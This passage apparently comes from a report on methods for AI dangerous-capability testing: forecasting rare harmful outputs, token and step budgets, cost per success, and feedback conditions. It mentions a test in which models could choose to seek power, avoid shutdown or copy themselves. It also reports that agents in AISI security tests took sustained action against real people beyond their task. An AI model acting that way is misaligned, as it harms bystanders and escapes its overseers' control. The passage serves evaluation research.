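Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the highest probability of producing the behaviour is 1 in 1,000, or 10^(−3), and the tenth highest is 1 in 10,000, or 10^(−4). The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 3/4. For 100,000 prompts the exponent becomes −3 × 3/4 × 3/4, or about −1.7, so the worst prompt should produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

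In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 prompts, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in a real job.

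A tenfold error is large when it is the difference between a hundred cases and a thousand. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while going from a test of 1,000 prompts to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend that far, but nobody has checked. They also assumed that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and an attacker who studies the model will break that assumption.

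In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its security tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that this happened in a small number of runs. A test with one run per model would probably have missed it.

### What a test should allow

A test meant to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous should allow at least the steps, time and attempts available to a determined user. Many tests allow much less. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) stops its agents after 150 steps on some security tasks and 500 on others, allows two hours per task and counts success over three attempts. These limits may suit its own tasks, but GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so its twelve successful runs there would all have failed under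 a two-hour limit.

McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report scores over a range of budgets, state the rules of the test, and compare models at equal budgets. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more computation no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. These limits were still published inconsistently when AISI and Irregular wrote about them.

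Irregular proposes another measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This allows a fair comparison between a strong model and many attempts by a cheap one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, so a model that costs $1.19 per run would match it with one success in 141 runs. At that success rate, ten runs would have only about a 7% chance of producing a success, while about 420 runs, costing some $500, would have a 95% chance. The statistical part of the objection is therefore inexpensive to test for the cheapest models.

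AISI used to give agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident it restricted that access, and the agents on Zero Energy had none. The restriction protects bystanders, but it probably makes the tests understate what an attacker could do.

Larger token budgets also have drawbacks. AISI limits its short security tasks to 2.5 million tokens when it measures trends, because without the limit recent models succeed too often for it to calculate the longest task they can do. Beyond some point, extra tokens only prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI also cites results suggesting that the gains from larger budgets may not hold for all software tasks. These results come from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete.

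The type of feedback matters at least as much as the budget. In one of two conditions, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. An intruder gets this information, but someone asking a difficult factual question doesn't, so for such questions the score from that condition overstates how well the model would do for a user.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' complaint that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, since GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of security benchmarks. AISI's runs on The Last Ones fit that comparison, at least for the April version, but they don't settle whether the danger was exaggerated, because the two models could be equally dangerous.
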